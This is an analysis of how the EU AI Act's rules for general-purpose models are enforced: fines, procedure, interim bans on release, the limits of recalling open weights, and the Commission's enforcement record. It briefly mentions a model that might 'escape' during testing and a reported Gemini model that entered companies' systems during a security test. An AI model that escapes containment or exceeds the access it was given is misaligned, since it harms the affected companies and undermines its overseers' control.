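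### How fines give requests force

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of four things:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to answer a request for information under Article 91, or answers incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- refuses access for an evaluation under Article 92.

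The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request to withdraw its model, even without proving another infringement.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds: 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare gives a lower limit of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 has no lower tier. Lawfare's figures match the limit in Article 99 for misleading national authorities or notified bodies, which may explain the discrepancy. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the 3 per cent or €15 million limit and notes that refusing an information request is enough for a fine.

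For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, 3 per cent is €1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. This is more than €15 million, so it is the maximum fine.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent is €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, which is 7.5 per cent of turnover.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of its turnover. Article 99 applies the lower limit to small and medium-sized makers of AI systems, but Article 101 has no such rule for makers of models. The Commission must still consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or the Code of Practice.

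A single fine may not persuade a very profitable company to comply quickly. The usual remedy is a periodic penalty payment, which grows each day until the company complies. The Digital Services Act allows up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, which for the €50 billion company would be nearly €7 million a day. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments but does not provide a procedure or a maximum. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Uuk (2026) asked the Commission to fill this gap. The final regulation only sets time limits for such payments. It probably could not have done more, because a new penalty needs a basis in the Act.

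### From preliminary findings to court

Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. It can ask for more time before the deadline, but the Commission may ignore a late reply. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence.

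The draft of March 2026 allowed 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases, in its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The Commission chose a figure between its draft and the industry's request.

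Once the provider has received the preliminary findings, it can see the Commission's file. It receives the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally read the whole file unredacted, except for the Commission's internal documents, but they may not pass the secrets on to the provider.

The Commission then imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the provider gave misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. The draft would have allowed this "at any time", and CCIA Europe wanted reopening limited to significant new evidence. The final text drops "at any time", but the grounds it lists are only examples, so providers gain little extra certainty.

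The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues, the five years start when it ends. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. The period stops running while a court reviews the Commission's decision.

Article 101(5) gives the EU courts unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can replace the Commission's judgement with their own and cancel, reduce or increase a fine. When the Commission requests that a provider withdraw a model, the courts can only decide whether the request was lawful. Challenging either decision in court does not automatically suspend it.

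### An urgent order before release

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation goes further than Article 93. Before opening proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order interim measures against a provider, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It may do so only when the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. There must also be a prima facie infringement, meaning that the available evidence points to a breach that the Commission has not yet fully established.

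If a company planned to release a model on 1 October and an employee told the AI Office in September that it had skipped its tests for cyberattacks, the Commission could treat the missing tests as a prima facie breach of Article 55 and order the company not to release the model. Such an order is the closest the EU's rules for models come to blocking a release in advance, but it works very differently from authorisation.

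| | Authorisation | Interim order |
|---|---|---|
| If the authority does nothing | The product stays off the market | The release goes ahead |
| Who must make the case | The company shows that the product qualifies | The Commission shows urgency and a prima facie infringement |
| Who is affected | Every company with a product of that kind | One provider |
| Duration | Until the authority approves the product | Provisional, but with no fixed end date |

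The difference between authorisation and interim measures matters most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. An authorisation system would require the company to produce better evidence before releasing the model, whereas with interim measures the company can release it unless the Commission already has enough evidence to stop it.

The company might also argue that it has no duties to breach before release. The Commission's public statements somewhat weaken its own case on this point. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that it will not apply the rules during testing unless a model escapes, and The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes Regnier making a similar point. Neither statement covers a company that is quietly finishing inadequate tests in its laboratory.

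The Commission has a better argument under its guidelines, which apply the duties from the start of pre-training. Its case would be strongest for an upgrade to a model already on sale.

Article 5(3) gives only the example of keeping a model off the market, so Uuk asked the Commission to confirm that it could also act against models already in use. The Commission did not change the text, but the word "including" leaves room for other measures. A company that supplies a model through an API also makes it available again every day.

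Uuk also wanted the Commission to be able to order interim measures after opening proceedings, but the final regulation still allows them only before. This is strange, because a serious danger may emerge during an investigation, and the Digital Services Act allows interim measures once proceedings have opened.

### Is the legal basis sufficient?

The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act. Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) requires it to set arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures, nor do the regulation's recitals. It is hard to see an interim ban on releasing a model as a detail of an evaluation. The ban is not obviously part of proceedings for a fine either, since the Commission must order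 it before those proceedings begin.

CCIA Europe objected to the draft, arguing that the AI Act and the market surveillance regulation allow such measures only for AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create powers missing from the law it implements. It wanted Article 5(3) removed, or at least limited to cases with evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. It also objected that the draft gave providers no right to be heard.

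Uuk strongly supported the power, because failures in a model can spread quickly to the products built on it. He described interim measures as indispensable to credible product safety law and consistent with the EU's precautionary principle, under which authorities may act before the science is certain. This is a good argument for the power, but it doesn't show that the Commission could give itself that power.

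A 1980 competition case gives the Commission a better legal argument. In that case, brought by the retailer Camera Care, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures although the regulation it was enforcing did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the power to order companies to end an infringement could otherwise become ineffective. The Commission could likewise argue that its power to have a model restricted under Article 93(1)(c) implies a power to stop a release in an emergency, and that Article 5(3) merely sets out how to use it.

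A 1984 case brought by Ford weakens the comparison, because the Court annulled interim measures that went beyond what the Commission could have ordered in its final decision. Under Article 93 the Commission can only "request" a restriction, so a provider could argue that an interim order would also exceed the Commission's final powers. Legislators also wrote interim measures expressly into the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and could have done the same in the AI Act.

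The objection to the legal basis is strong enough that a provider facing an order would almost certainly raise it in court. The complaint about the right to be heard is weaker, since Article 94 already gives model providers that right. In urgent cases the Commission may act before hearing the provider, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

An interim order could also be difficult to enforce. The Digital Services Act expressly provides for fines when a company disobeys one. Article 101 of the AI Act does not, so the Commission would have to punish the underlying infringement or persuade a court that the order counted as a measure under Article 93. It could avoid all these problems by making a request under Article 93(1)(c) with a very short deadline, because the Act directly provides for such requests and clearly allows fines for ignoring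 them.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Critics of the Act's design can object that action after release comes too late to undo the harm. The strength of this objection depends on how the company released the model.

If customers reach the model through an API, the company still has the only working copy. The company can block users in the EU, remove a dangerous ability or shut the model down, and each of these takes effect for everyone at once. CCIA Europe warned that measures against a model could disrupt a broad range of applications built on it. For example, a firm whose customer-service assistant runs on the model might have to find a replacement overnight. Cutting off access stops people from using the model to cause harm, but it can't take back a computer virus that somebody has already written with the model's help.

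A company can delete an open-weight model's files from its page on a public repository, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already downloaded. A recall would therefore be little more than a request that those people delete their copies. They can keep running the model on their own machines, share it, and train it further to remove the safeguards. Releasing a safer version doesn't solve the problem either, because users don't have to install it.

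National authorities could still act against companies that build the downloaded model into unlawful AI systems. That helps with a bank or a hospital, which authorities can find and which has a reputation to protect, but not with an anonymous criminal.

CCIA Europe used the same fact to argue against interim measures, calling them potentially "technically unworkable, especially for open-source models". This is true of an order that arrives after publication, but a company can comply with an earlier one because it still controls every copy. The difficulty is therefore a reason for the Commission to act early.

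The best reply to the objection is that the early notice and the provider's other duties before release give the Commission several chances to intervene before the model is released. Providers have reason to take those duties seriously because they risk a large fine. If the Commission learns of a serious breach in time, it can try to stop the upload with an interim order. Some open-weight releases also add little danger, because equally capable models can already be downloaded.

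This reply is fairly convincing for hosted models, but for open weights it depends on whether the Commission understands the danger before the upload, which the Act's reporting arrangements do not guarantee. Since the notice contains no test results and the full Model Report may arrive after release, an official could first read about a dangerous ability after thousands of people already have the weights. Requiring providers to send the full report some weeks before publishing the weights would solve much of this problem, even without a licence.

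### How quickly the Commission acts

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act is the best available evidence of how quickly it might act under the AI Act. Lawfare notes that the Commission opened its first case, against X, within months of gaining its powers in August 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission opened the X case in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million almost two years later, in December 2025.

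Other cases have taken longer. In early December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (dpa-AFX, *Meta Faces EU Preliminary Breach Finding Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Meta can still respond before a final decision. The Commission had opened proceedings over deceptive advertising on those services in April 2024, so if this finding belongs to the same case, it took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding.

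At that pace, an AI company might release several new models before the Commission had fined it for the first. The fine could still deter other companies, but it would not help people harmed in the meantime.

The TikTok Lite case went much faster. This version of the app rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos, and the Commission feared that it was addictive. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme as an interim measure. TikTok suspended the programme itself two days later. It then committed to withdrawing the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding on 5 August, 105 days after the case began.

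The TikTok case suggests that the Commission can get results in days when it threatens an urgent order and the company can comply by switching something off, as the provider of a hosted model could. The case is much weaker evidence for open weights, because TikTok could easily end its programme, while a provider cannot easily recall weights that others have downloaded. The Commission also had a clear power to order interim measures against TikTok, which made its threat more credible than one based on Article 5(3) might be.

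### No measure or fine by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no requested measure, binding commitment, interim order or fine under the AI Act's rules for models appears to be public. Hardwareluxx reported no sanction in October. According to Uuk's newsletter, the signatories of the November open letter to the European Council were still asking for steps up to market removal and fines. Private dialogues may have produced informal promises, which the Commission would not have to publish.

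Four months is a short time by the standards of the Digital Services Act. The Commission says the rules have already made companies hand over information, The New Indian Express reports, although Regnier would not give details.

The same article describes doubts about whether the Commission will go further. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, wanted political backing and more technical staff for the AI Office, which had about 125 employees in October. Most of the leading developers are American, and earlier EU investigations of technology companies had already angered Washington. The problem now extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

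The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November restarted the limitation period for the conduct they concern. If the Act covered that conduct, the Commission now has until at least November 2031 to impose a fine.
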